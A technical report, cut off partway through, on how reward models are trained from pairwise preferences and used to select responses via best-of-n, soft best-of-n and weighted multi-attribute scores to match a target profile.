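# Using reward models to select responses that match a chosen attribute profile

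## How pairwise preferences become a single score

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns one number for the response. Developers usually build it from a language model and train it on pairwise preferences, which are records of which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. The higher the number, the more often people should pick that response over another. Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a set of methods for turning a model that only continues text into an assistant whose answers people like.

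The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes two uses for a finished reward model: training a language model and selecting responses. In training, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. In selection, the base model, which is the language model that writes the candidate responses, does not change. It writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each finished response, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Researchers call this procedure best-of-n.

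This report focuses on choosing among finished responses because this method lets the goal change from one request to the next. If someone wants a correct, brief, moderately simple answer today and a long technical one tomorrow, the selection rule can change without retraining the language model. However, an ordinary reward model gives users no way to specify such a request because of how its score is derived.

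### Collecting the pairs

An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Annotators often use a graded scale, commonly with five points from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points, an even number, which rules out ties. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and record only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

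Developers can also produce preference pairs with less human effort. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, annotators ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. If a dataset already rates each response's quality, developers can pair the top-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

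"Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred a response to the other one in the pair. As Lambert points out, both responses may be wrong, or both right, and the annotator still picks one. The data also omits the reason for the choice, so a response preferred for its accuracy is recorded the same way as one preferred for its brevity or its tidy bullet points.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that a judge prefers response i to response j with probability

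P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A response of strength 3 should therefore beat a response of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Strengths have to stay positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so developers write p = eʳ and let the network output r, which can take any value. Dividing top and bottom by eʳ¹ gives the usual form:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

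The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. If two responses have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the gap is 1.0, and σ(1.0) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time.

Training runs this calculation in reverse. The developer starts from a language model and adds a small linear layer, which reads the model's internal state at the end of the response and outputs a single number. For each recorded pair the network scores both responses, and the developer adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Maximising that probability is the same as minimising the loss

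loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

which amounts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, to logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is small when the network already scored the chosen response well above the rejected one and large when it had them the wrong way round:

| Score gap, y₁ minus y₂ | Predicted share preferring y₁ | Loss if the annotator chose y₁ | Loss if the annotator chose y₂ |
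|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The size of each correction equals the probability that the network gave to the response the annotator did not choose. At a gap of 1, each choice of y₁ produces a correction of 0.27 that widens the gap, and each choice of y₂ produces a correction of 0.73 that narrows it. If 73% of annotators choose y₁, the corrections cancel and the gap stays at 1. The gap therefore reflects how the choices split, not how strong the preferences are. A gap of 1 could mean that everyone mildly prefers y₁ and chooses it 73% of the time, or that about three quarters of people strongly prefer y₁ and the rest strongly prefer y₂.

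Meta's Llama 2 team tried to restore information about the strength of each preference by subtracting a margin from the score difference in the loss. If annotators had rated one response 5 and the other 2, the margin was 3, and the network had to score the first more than 3 points above the second to get a low loss. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements.

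The assumption works well enough to remain the default, but its failures matter to anyone who cares about attributes. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that people's choices sometimes run in a circle, because different attributes decide different comparisons. Suppose people prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its brevity. No three scores can reproduce these preferences, because the gaps A − B, B − C and C − A would all have to be positive, but they always add up to zero.

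The other failure is harder to spot because the scores fit the data perfectly. Annotators who aren't reading closely fall back on habits, such as picking the more concise answer or the one in a familiar format. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a consistent habit of this kind becomes part of the fitted score, and that it reverses the order of a pair whenever it outweighs the difference the annotator noticed. If the noticed difference favours the longer answer by 0.4 and habit favours the shorter one by 0.9, the reward model learns a gap of 0.5 in favour of the shorter answer. The score alone doesn't show how much of that gap came from judgement and how much from habit.

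### Why "a score of 1.5" names nothing

The loss contains only the difference between two scores, and both scores belong to the same prompt. Let f(x) be any function of the prompt x alone, and define new scores r′ = r + f(x). Then

r′₁ − r′₂ = (r₁ + f(x)) − (r₂ + f(x)) = r₁ − r₂

and every predicted preference stays exactly as it was. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 for two answers about tides could as well be 12.0 and 11.0, or −3.0 and −4.0. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so a reward model might add 10 to everything it scores about tides and subtract 5 from everything about tax law, and no pairwise preference in the training data would count against it. A trained network does settle on some offset for each prompt, but the training data gave it no grounds for that one over another.

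Scores therefore support comparisons only between responses to the same prompt. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that a response that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 2 on another. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about subject areas. If annotators only compared poems with poems and code with code, the data give no basis for ranking a poem against a piece of code. A single score is also not a probability. For uses that need one, such as deciding whether an answer is safe enough to send, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends fitting a separate calibration step on top of the score.

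The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, but the size of the gap between two scores is fixed. Doubling all the scores would turn a 73% prediction into an 88% one and change the loss, so Raheja and Pochhi's description of the reward as "scale-free" is imprecise.

The arbitrary zero point of each prompt's scores causes problems in training, where the algorithm adjusts one set of weights on many prompts at once without accounting for their different offsets. It doesn't affect the choice among responses to a single prompt, because adding 10 to every candidate's score doesn't change which one scores highest.

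A person who wants an answer of medium length cannot ask for it by specifying a score, such as 1.5. That may be the best score in the batch on one prompt and the worst on another. Even if the offset were fixed, many different responses could receive the same score, so it would not correspond to a particular length, level of difficulty or degree of correctness. For example, a thorough 400-word answer and a slightly flawed 60-word answer can tie exactly. Lambert describes preference modelling as, at best, compressing many dimensions into one number, and those dimensions can't be recovered from the number alone.

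### Rating attributes instead

An attribute is a property of a response that people can rate on a scale. To learn about attributes directly, developers can ask annotators to rate responses instead of choosing between them. HelpSteer2, a dataset that Wang and colleagues built at Nvidia, is the standard public example. It contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

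More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users had posted their conversations. The team removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code because the annotators, about 1,000 people in the United States, had no expertise in either. At least three annotators rated each response, and two more joined when the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness. Each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which helped keep the ratings consistent.

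The table gives each attribute's mean, how well annotators agreed when rating it, and how closely it tracked helpfulness. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Attribute | Mean rating (0–4) | Agreement between annotators | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
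| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The agreement figures slightly overstate how much annotators agreed, because they were calculated after filtering. Wang and colleagues kept the three most concordant ratings where they had more than three, and dropped prompts on which annotators still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The team and its vendor excluded roughly half of the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness was initially 0.47. Agreement on coherence and complexity stayed low even after filtering, so people would only partly agree on whether a response meets a request for "complexity 2".

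The last column shows that helpfulness and correctness are almost the same attribute in this dataset. Verbosity has almost no linear relationship with either, and helpfulness accounts for less than 1% of the variation in it. A score that tracks overall helpfulness will therefore be a poor guide for someone who cares about length. More correctness is nearly always better, but more verbosity is not inherently better or worse, so a person has to say which level they want.

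Instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these ratings directly. Its final layer outputs five numbers instead of one, and the loss is the squared difference between each number and the annotators' rating. This removes the floating zero, because a predicted correctness of 3 corresponds to an annotator rating of 3 on any prompt. Comparisons across prompts still depend on how consistently annotators rate, and their ratings may depend on which responses they saw. The average response in HelpSteer2 is about three times as long as in the original HelpSteer dataset, yet the mean verbosity rating rose only from 1.53 to 2.00.

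Converting ratings into preferences is also easier than converting preferences into ratings. To create pairs of chosen and rejected responses for another experiment, the team chose the response with the higher helpfulness rating and discarded ties. This left 7,221 pairs from roughly 10,150 training prompts. The pairs do not include the ratings for the other four attributes, and no procedure could recover those ratings from the pairs.

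### Target profiles and steerability

A target profile is the list of attribute values, or the written description of them, that the selected response should match. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) write it as a vector of desired values between 0 and 1. They rescale the HelpSteer2 ratings to the same range, so a rating of 2 out of 4 becomes 0.5. "Correct, brief, moderately simple" might become correctness 1, verbosity 0.25 and complexity 0.25, with helpfulness and coherence left open. Five attributes with five levels each give 3,125 complete profiles. Wang and colleagues used one of these when they trained a language model to write responses with requested attribute values. Their profile had the highest value for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and the middle value for complexity and verbosity.

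Steerability is how much the selection changes in the correct way when the target profile changes. A selector that returned a different response at random for every new profile would have no steerability, even though its selections would change a great deal.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define a formal counterpart to this idea in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, where they ask how one AI system might serve people with different values. They call a model steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes A if, given an input x and an attribute a from A, it produces a response that faithfully reflects a, meaning the response is consistent with a or follows from it. Their attributes are broader than verbosity and correctness and include political philosophies, cultures and moral values. They distinguish steerable pluralism from Overton pluralism, where the model presents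 every reasonable answer, and from distributional pluralism, where it gives each answer as often as some population would. Returning a single response for a stated profile is a form of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) keep the definition in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, and stress that the response must faithfully reflect the stated condition, so a mere change in the output is not enough.

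Sorensen and colleagues also define steerability for trade-offs between several objectives. Suppose a rule f combines the objectives into one number, such as by valuing correctness and penalising length. A model is steerable across a set of such rules if, for each rule f in the set, it scores at least as well on f when steered to f as when steered to any other rule in the set. Read literally, this definition includes a model that behaves the same whatever rule it is steered to, since its score on f never changes. Their companion measure is more useful. It steers the model to each rule in turn, scores it on that rule, and adds up the results. A model that adapts can raise its score on many rules at once, beyond what a single fixed behaviour would earn.

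An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model does not take the target profile as an input, so given two responses to a prompt, it picks the same one for all 3,125 profiles. That choice will be right for some profiles by luck, but the model's steerability is still zero. Adams and colleagues include such models in their experiments only as a baseline.

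## Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses

Best-of-n returns whichever of n independently sampled responses the reward model scores highest:

returned response = the yₖ with the largest r(x, yₖ), for k = 1, …, n

If four answers about tides score 1.0, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.0, the user sees the second one. Best-of-n needs no extra training, so it works with any base model that a developer can sample from. Each answer the user sees requires generating and scoring n responses, although the responses can be generated in parallel. The reward model doesn't influence how the responses are written, unlike in methods that steer the base model during generation.

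### Win rate and divergence

Two numbers describe the effect of best-of-n: how often its answer beats an ordinary one, and how far it moves the output from what the base model would normally write.

The win rate is the probability that the returned response outscores one fresh response from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give a short argument for its value. Draw n + 1 responses from the base model, hand n of them to best-of-n and keep the last as the opponent. All n + 1 came from the same source, so if no two scores tie, each is equally likely to be the highest. The opponent wins only if it is the highest, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). Therefore

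win rate = n / (n + 1)

and for n = 16 it is 16/17, or 94%.

Kullback-Leibler divergence is the usual measure of distance from the base model. It is the logarithm of the factor by which selection changes a response's probability, averaged over the responses that selection returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A small divergence suggests that the output keeps most of the base model's abilities, including those the reward model doesn't measure.

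To calculate it, give each response a percentile u between 0 and 1, the share of the base model's output that scores lower. A single draw from the base model is equally likely to land at any percentile. The highest of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the factor by which best-of-n has changed the probability of a response at u. The average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u for the highest of n draws is −1/n. This gives

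divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Win rate | Divergence formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 5.93 |

At n = 16, the returned response is typically about 6 times as probable as under the base model, since e^1.84 is about 6.3. No response can become more than n times as probable, which is one reason a rare target needs many samples.

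Both formulas assume that ties never occur. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) states them as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that in general they are upper bounds. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the good output, so the divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The win rate levels off at 75%, because half of the opponents are the same good output and tie.

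The formulas are accurate when the base model is unlikely to write the same response twice in a batch, as with most long answers. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the divergence formula was already loose at around n = 20. They saw similar patterns when they used negative response length as the reward, so that best-of-n picked the shortest answer.

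Best-of-n is also close to the most efficient way to raise the win rate. Gui and colleagues compare it with the best possible reweighting of the base model's responses at the same divergence and find a gap of less than one percentage point, largest at n = 2. But all of these results use the same score to select the response and to decide whether it won. The 94% win rate at n = 16 would therefore hold even if the reward model measured something irrelevant, such as the number of commas, as long as ties were rare.

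### Only the order of the scores counts

Best-of-n uses only which response scores highest. The arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores therefore doesn't affect the choice, and neither would doubling the scores or applying any other strictly increasing function to them. The only setting is n, which controls how strongly the method selects for high scores but not which attributes the scores favor.

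On average, the returned response sits at percentile n/(n + 1) of the score, so drawing more samples moves it towards the top. Suppose the responses someone wants all lie in the middle fifth of the score distribution, perhaps because the score rises with length and they want a medium-length answer. A single sample lands there 20% of the time. Best-of-n lands there with probability 0.6ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ, which is 10% at n = 4 and 0.03% at n = 16. The 16 candidates very likely include a response in that range, but best-of-n almost never returns it.

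### Soft best-of-n

A gentler rule chooses among the candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, sample n responses as before and then return candidate i with probability

exp(rᵢ/λ) / [exp(r₁/λ) + … + exp(rₙ/λ)]

The temperature λ is a positive number. As λ approaches zero, the highest-scoring candidate takes all the probability and the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows very large, every candidate becomes equally likely, which amounts to taking one sample from the base model. For the four answers about tides, the selection probabilities are:

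| Score | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 86% | 64% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 24% | 28% |
| 0.0 | 2% | 9% | 20% |
| −1.0 | 0.2% | 3% | 14% |

Soft best-of-n depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Adding 10 to every score still makes no difference, because it multiplies every term by the same factor. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. With two candidates and λ = 1, the rule is the Bradley-Terry formula, so it returns each response as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it.

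The temperature λ sets the trade-off between a higher score and closeness to the base model. With unlimited samples, soft best-of-n would produce a tilted distribution, in which each response's base-model probability is multiplied by exp(r/λ) and then rescaled so the total is 1. No other distribution achieves a higher average score for the same divergence from the base model. Verdun and colleagues prove that the divergence between the tilted distribution and the one produced with n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n for scores between 0 and 1. With 16 samples and λ = 0.5, this bound is 0.09 nats, but at λ = 0.1 the same guarantee would take about 64,000 samples. At low temperatures, the tilted distribution favors high-scoring responses that a small batch may not contain.

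Verdun and colleagues also give an example with three possible outputs in which ordinary best-of-n stays visibly short of the ideal trade-off until n is about 50. This is consistent with Gui and colleagues' result, because they measure win rate rather than average score and assume that each individual response is unlikely. Both rules have the same limitation for matching a target. The highest-scoring candidate is the most likely pick at every temperature, so λ, like n, only controls how strongly the selection favors higher scores.

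### When a higher score means a worse answer

The evaluation so far has used the same score that was used to select the responses. A learned score only estimates what people want, so selecting too strongly for high scores can make responses worse even as their scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

This can happen even with a reward model that is nearly always right. Suppose 1% of the base model's responses are confident nonsense, and the reward model ranks these above everything else although they are the worst of all. It orders the other 99% perfectly. In a random pair, it errs only when exactly one response is nonsense, so it is right about 98% of the time. But best-of-n returns nonsense whenever the batch contains any, which happens 15% of the time at n = 16 and 92% at n = 256. Larger batches are likely to contain better good answers, but they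 are also more likely to contain the rare responses that the reward model gets badly wrong.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the effect measurable by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, who would have cost too much for the number of responses involved. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised against each proxy with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, and checked the results against the gold score. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence from the base model and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. The fitted curves changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so they could predict the gold score that optimising against a given proxy would produce. A larger base model gained less from the optimisation, and the gap between proxy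 and gold scores was about as large as with a smaller one.

Their work left open how the safe amount of selection depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address this with a simplified model in which the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let K be the divergence allowed, M the number of pairwise preferences, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

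σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is smaller, more sampling can still help. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, more sampling cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. Adding data raises the limit only slowly. On the simplest reading of the formula, with p = 1, going from 600 preferences to 300,000 raises it by about 40%.

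To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences. They evaluated the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than the √log M curve when the gold model's labels were noisy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact form of the law. It also used a model instead of human judges.

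Soft best-of-n offers some protection against reward model errors, because it does not select a badly overrated response every time one appears. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) analyse this method in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* and report that the smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor.

### Two verdicts on best-of-n

Researchers disagree on whether best-of-n, with a well-chosen n, is the best way to use an imperfect score. The answer depends on coverage, which is how much probability the base model gives to the desired responses.

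Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage against an ideal model π* that writes the wanted responses. They take the ratio of a response's probability under π* to its probability under the base model, and average it over the responses that π* writes:

C = average of π*(y) / π_base(y), for y drawn from π*

If the wanted responses make up one twentieth of the base model's output and π* produces only those responses, in the same relative proportions, then every ratio is 20 and C = 20. A larger C means worse coverage.

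Their analysis assumes that each response has a true numerical reward, and it judges a method by the average true reward of what it returns. It measures the reward model's error as ε², the mean squared difference between the learned score and the true reward on the base model's own responses. With these assumptions, the shortfall of best-of-n relative to π* is at most, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor,

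C/n + √(n·ε²)

The C/n term falls as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The √(n·ε²) term rises, because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as probable, and so can make the average squared error among the responses it returns up to n times as large. The best n balances these two terms and leaves a shortfall of about ε^(2/3), for fixed coverage. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n cannot improve on this rate at any n, although another method can reach a shortfall proportional to ε. With ε = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, the two shortfalls are roughly 0.046 and 0.01.

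Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves this with a cutoff score. Responses below the cutoff get no weight, and the others get a weight proportional to how far their score exceeds it. The method calculates the cutoff from the batch so that the weights average 1, then goes through the candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. A separate parameter limits how much more probable any response can become, however large the batch. The method is pessimistic in that it discounts high scores on responses the base model would rarely write. Extra samples therefore cannot push its results below a guaranteed level.

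Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics and science questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, relative to the base model Phi-3-Mini, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K:

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% ± 1.1 | +0.9% ± 0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% ± 1.1 | +5.6% ± 0.9 |
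| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% ± 1.0 | +12.0% ± 0.9 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% ± 1.0 | +12.4% ± 0.9 |

Best-of-n did worse than a single sample with the weakest reward model. The pessimistic method had no advantage with the two strongest, and many of the differences across all tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers tuned its parameter but fixed n at 8,192.

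Huang and colleagues suspect that grading answers only as right or wrong hides the difference. When the ideal model is the base model restricted to correct answers, the ratio of its probability to the base model's is the same for every correct answer. Their theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal in that case, but has problems when quality varies by degrees and a few excellent responses are much rarer than the average ratio suggests.

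Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict by measuring success and error differently. Block worked on both papers. The new analysis measures success by a method's win rate against the base model, where the true reward determines which response wins. It measures reward-model error by ε_pw, the share of pairs of base-model responses that the learned score and the true reward order differently. A tie in only one of them counts as half a disagreement. Doubling the learned scores changes ε² but does not change ε_pw or the response that best-of-n selects. Sriraman and Block also point out that reward models learn from pairwise preferences, so it is unclear whether there is a true numerical reward or only an ordering of responses.

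They measure coverage by how much of π*'s probability exceeds M times the base model's. In the example where every ratio is 20, this excess is one half at M = 10 and zero at M = 20. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the win-rate shortfall of best-of-n is at most n·ε_pw plus the excess at M = n. They also prove that no method based on sampling and scoring can guarantee a better balance of these two terms, so best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

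| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Average true reward | Win rate against the base model under the true reward |
| Reward-model error | Mean squared difference from the true reward | Share of pairs in the wrong order |
| Best-of-n with a well-chosen n | Suboptimal in some cases | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with a very large n | Over-optimises | Over-optimises |

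The theorems are compatible. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the cases that hurt best-of-n involve a small set of rare responses whose true reward differs greatly from the learned score. These responses can change the average reward a lot, but each can lose only one comparison at a time, so they barely change the win rate. Which measure suits an application depends on whether the size of a failure matters, because win rate counts a dangerous medical answer and a slightly clumsy one as the same loss. If a developer has only pairwise preferences, though, the data may not contain the information needed to calculate an average reward.

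This result depends on tuning n properly. The right n depends on the reward model's error and the base model's coverage, and Huang and colleagues warn that the right value may be impossible to know for a particular prompt. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that samples N responses and returns one at random from the N/M highest-scoring. With N = 1,600 and M = 16, it picks from the best 100. Increasing N with M fixed only locates the top sixteenth more precisely, so large batches no longer cause over-optimisation, though someone still has to choose M.

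With a large batch, this variant produces nearly the same output as a threshold rule that Beirami and colleagues studied, which keeps sampling until a response scores high enough. Its stability comes with a slightly lower win rate. Picking from the top sixteenth gives a win rate of 96.9% under the learned score at a divergence of 2.77 nats, while best-of-42 reaches 97.7% at about the same divergence.

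### Win rate and one person's target

Both analyses assume a single true reward without specifying whose preferences it represents. If it represents what people in general prefer, a high win rate is weak evidence of whether the returned response fits one person's target.

Suppose a reward model's score rises with length and depends on nothing else. Four readers use it with best-of-n, and each compares the returned response with a fresh one from the base model. One wants the longest answer, one judges by a quality unrelated to length, one wants an answer as close as possible to the base model's median length, and one wants the shortest. Their own win rates follow from the percentile argument above:

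| Reader | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the longest | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Judges by something unrelated | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Wants median length | 50% | 38% | 12% | 3% |
| Wants the shortest | 50% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

The win rate under the reward model's own score is 94% at n = 16 for all four. If most people wanted long answers, best-of-n would do well in a survey, but the reader who wanted median length would still lose 88% of the time.

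Sriraman and Block's guarantee applies to an individual if that person's preferences replace the true reward. The error ε_pw is then the share of pairs on which the person disagrees with the score, and it can be large even when the reward model predicts the general public's preferences well. For someone who disagrees on 10% of pairs, n·ε_pw reaches 1 at n = 10, and the bound then guarantees nothing, because a win rate can't fall short by more than 1. The rate of disagreement alone also isn't enough to predict how further selection will affect a particular person. The reader who wants median length and the reader who judges by something unrelated both disagree with the score on half of all pairs, but more samples harm only the reader who wants median length.

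A higher temperature, the pessimistic weights and the random choice from the top of the batch all keep the output closer to what the base model would have written, which limits the harm to a reader who disagrees with the score. But a reader who wants responses of median length would still need a score that peaks at that length and falls on either side.

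## Scoring attributes separately and weighting them

If a reward model scores attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity separately, the user can decide how much each should count, which a single score doesn't allow. The usual way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Changing the weights lets a user ask for more or less of an attribute, but generally not for a medium amount.

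### One output per attribute

The HelpSteer2 reward model already works this way, with five outputs trained on annotators' ratings. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to 19 outputs, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety and verbosity. Its model, ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), was trained on ratings from eight datasets.

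ArmoRM builds on an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model that had learned from pairwise preferences. That model was frozen, and a new final layer was fitted to the ratings using ordinary linear regression on a CPU. The good results suggest that a reward model's internal state contains a lot of information about individual attributes that its single score doesn't show.

With attribute scores a₁ to aₖ and weights w₁ to wₖ, the weighted sum is

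score = w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + … + wₖ·aₖ

and best-of-n returns the candidate with the highest total. Wang and colleagues used a sum like this with HelpSteer2 to pick the best and worst of ten sampled responses to each prompt:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

These weights were chosen because they best separated good responses from bad ones on a public benchmark. Complexity and verbosity have a weight of zero.

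The weights determine how much of one attribute makes up for another. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and verbosity has a weight of −0.5, a response that is 0.2 more verbose has to be 0.1 more helpful to get the same score. An attribute's influence also depends on how much it varies, because one that barely differs between candidates has little effect on their ranking. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, helpfulness and correctness both have a standard deviation of 1.27, compared with 0.65 for coherence. Multiplying each attribute's weight by its standard deviation gives 0.83 for helpfulness, 1.02 for correctness and 0.29 for coherence, so coherence matters less than its weight of 0.45 suggests. Helpfulness and correctness are also so closely correlated that the formula nearly counts one quality twice.

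### Which candidates a weighted sum can select

Suppose the base model writes four answers and the reward model scores each from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and verbosity. The last two columns show the weighted sums for two pairs of weights, with the helpfulness weight first.

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Weights (1, 0.2) | Weights (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.45 |
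| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The first pair of weights selects A and the second selects C. With the helpfulness weight fixed at 1, A is selected when the verbosity weight is above −0.125 and C when it is below, so the choice switches at that point from the most verbose answer to the least verbose one. D is selected only if helpfulness has a negative weight. No weights select B, which a reader who wants a helpful answer of medium length would choose.

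On a plot with helpfulness on one axis and verbosity on the other, B lies inside the triangle formed by A, C and D. Its position is an average of theirs, with shares of 4/11, 4/11 and 3/11. Because a weighted sum is linear, the same average holds for the scores, whatever the weights:

score(B) = 4/11 · score(A) + 4/11 · score(C) + 3/11 · score(D)

An average can't exceed its largest input, so one of the other three always scores at least as high as B. B can tie for first only if both weights are zero. The same argument works for any number of candidates and attributes. Only candidates at the corners of the smallest convex shape that encloses the batch can win outright.

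A candidate can lose at every verbosity weight even if no other candidate is both more helpful and less verbose. This would happen to B if its helpfulness were 0.84, because it would lie just below the line from A to C, which passes through 0.85 at medium verbosity. At 0.86 B would win, but only for verbosity weights between −0.15 and −0.10.

Larger batches tend to make the problem worse, because they contain more extreme candidates that surround the ones in the middle. Scoring more attributes can help. Four candidates scored on three attributes usually form a pyramid with one candidate at each corner, so each one has a set of weights that selects it. But those weights depend on the other candidates' scores, which a user can't know in advance. A rule that picks the candidate closest to a stated target can return B directly, as the next section explains.

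### Weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM must combine its 19 outputs into one number to rank responses, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that no fixed set of weights suits every prompt. For example, safety should count heavily for prompts that could lead to dangerous answers, but very little for mathematics prompts.

In ArmoRM, a small neural network called a gating layer sets the weights. It takes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt as input and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The researchers trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of pairwise preferences, keeping the rest of the model frozen.

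Most of the 19 outputs rise with verbosity, so a sum without negative weights would favour long answers. To prevent this, the researchers first subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each output:

adjusted aᵢ = aᵢ − λᵢ · verbosity

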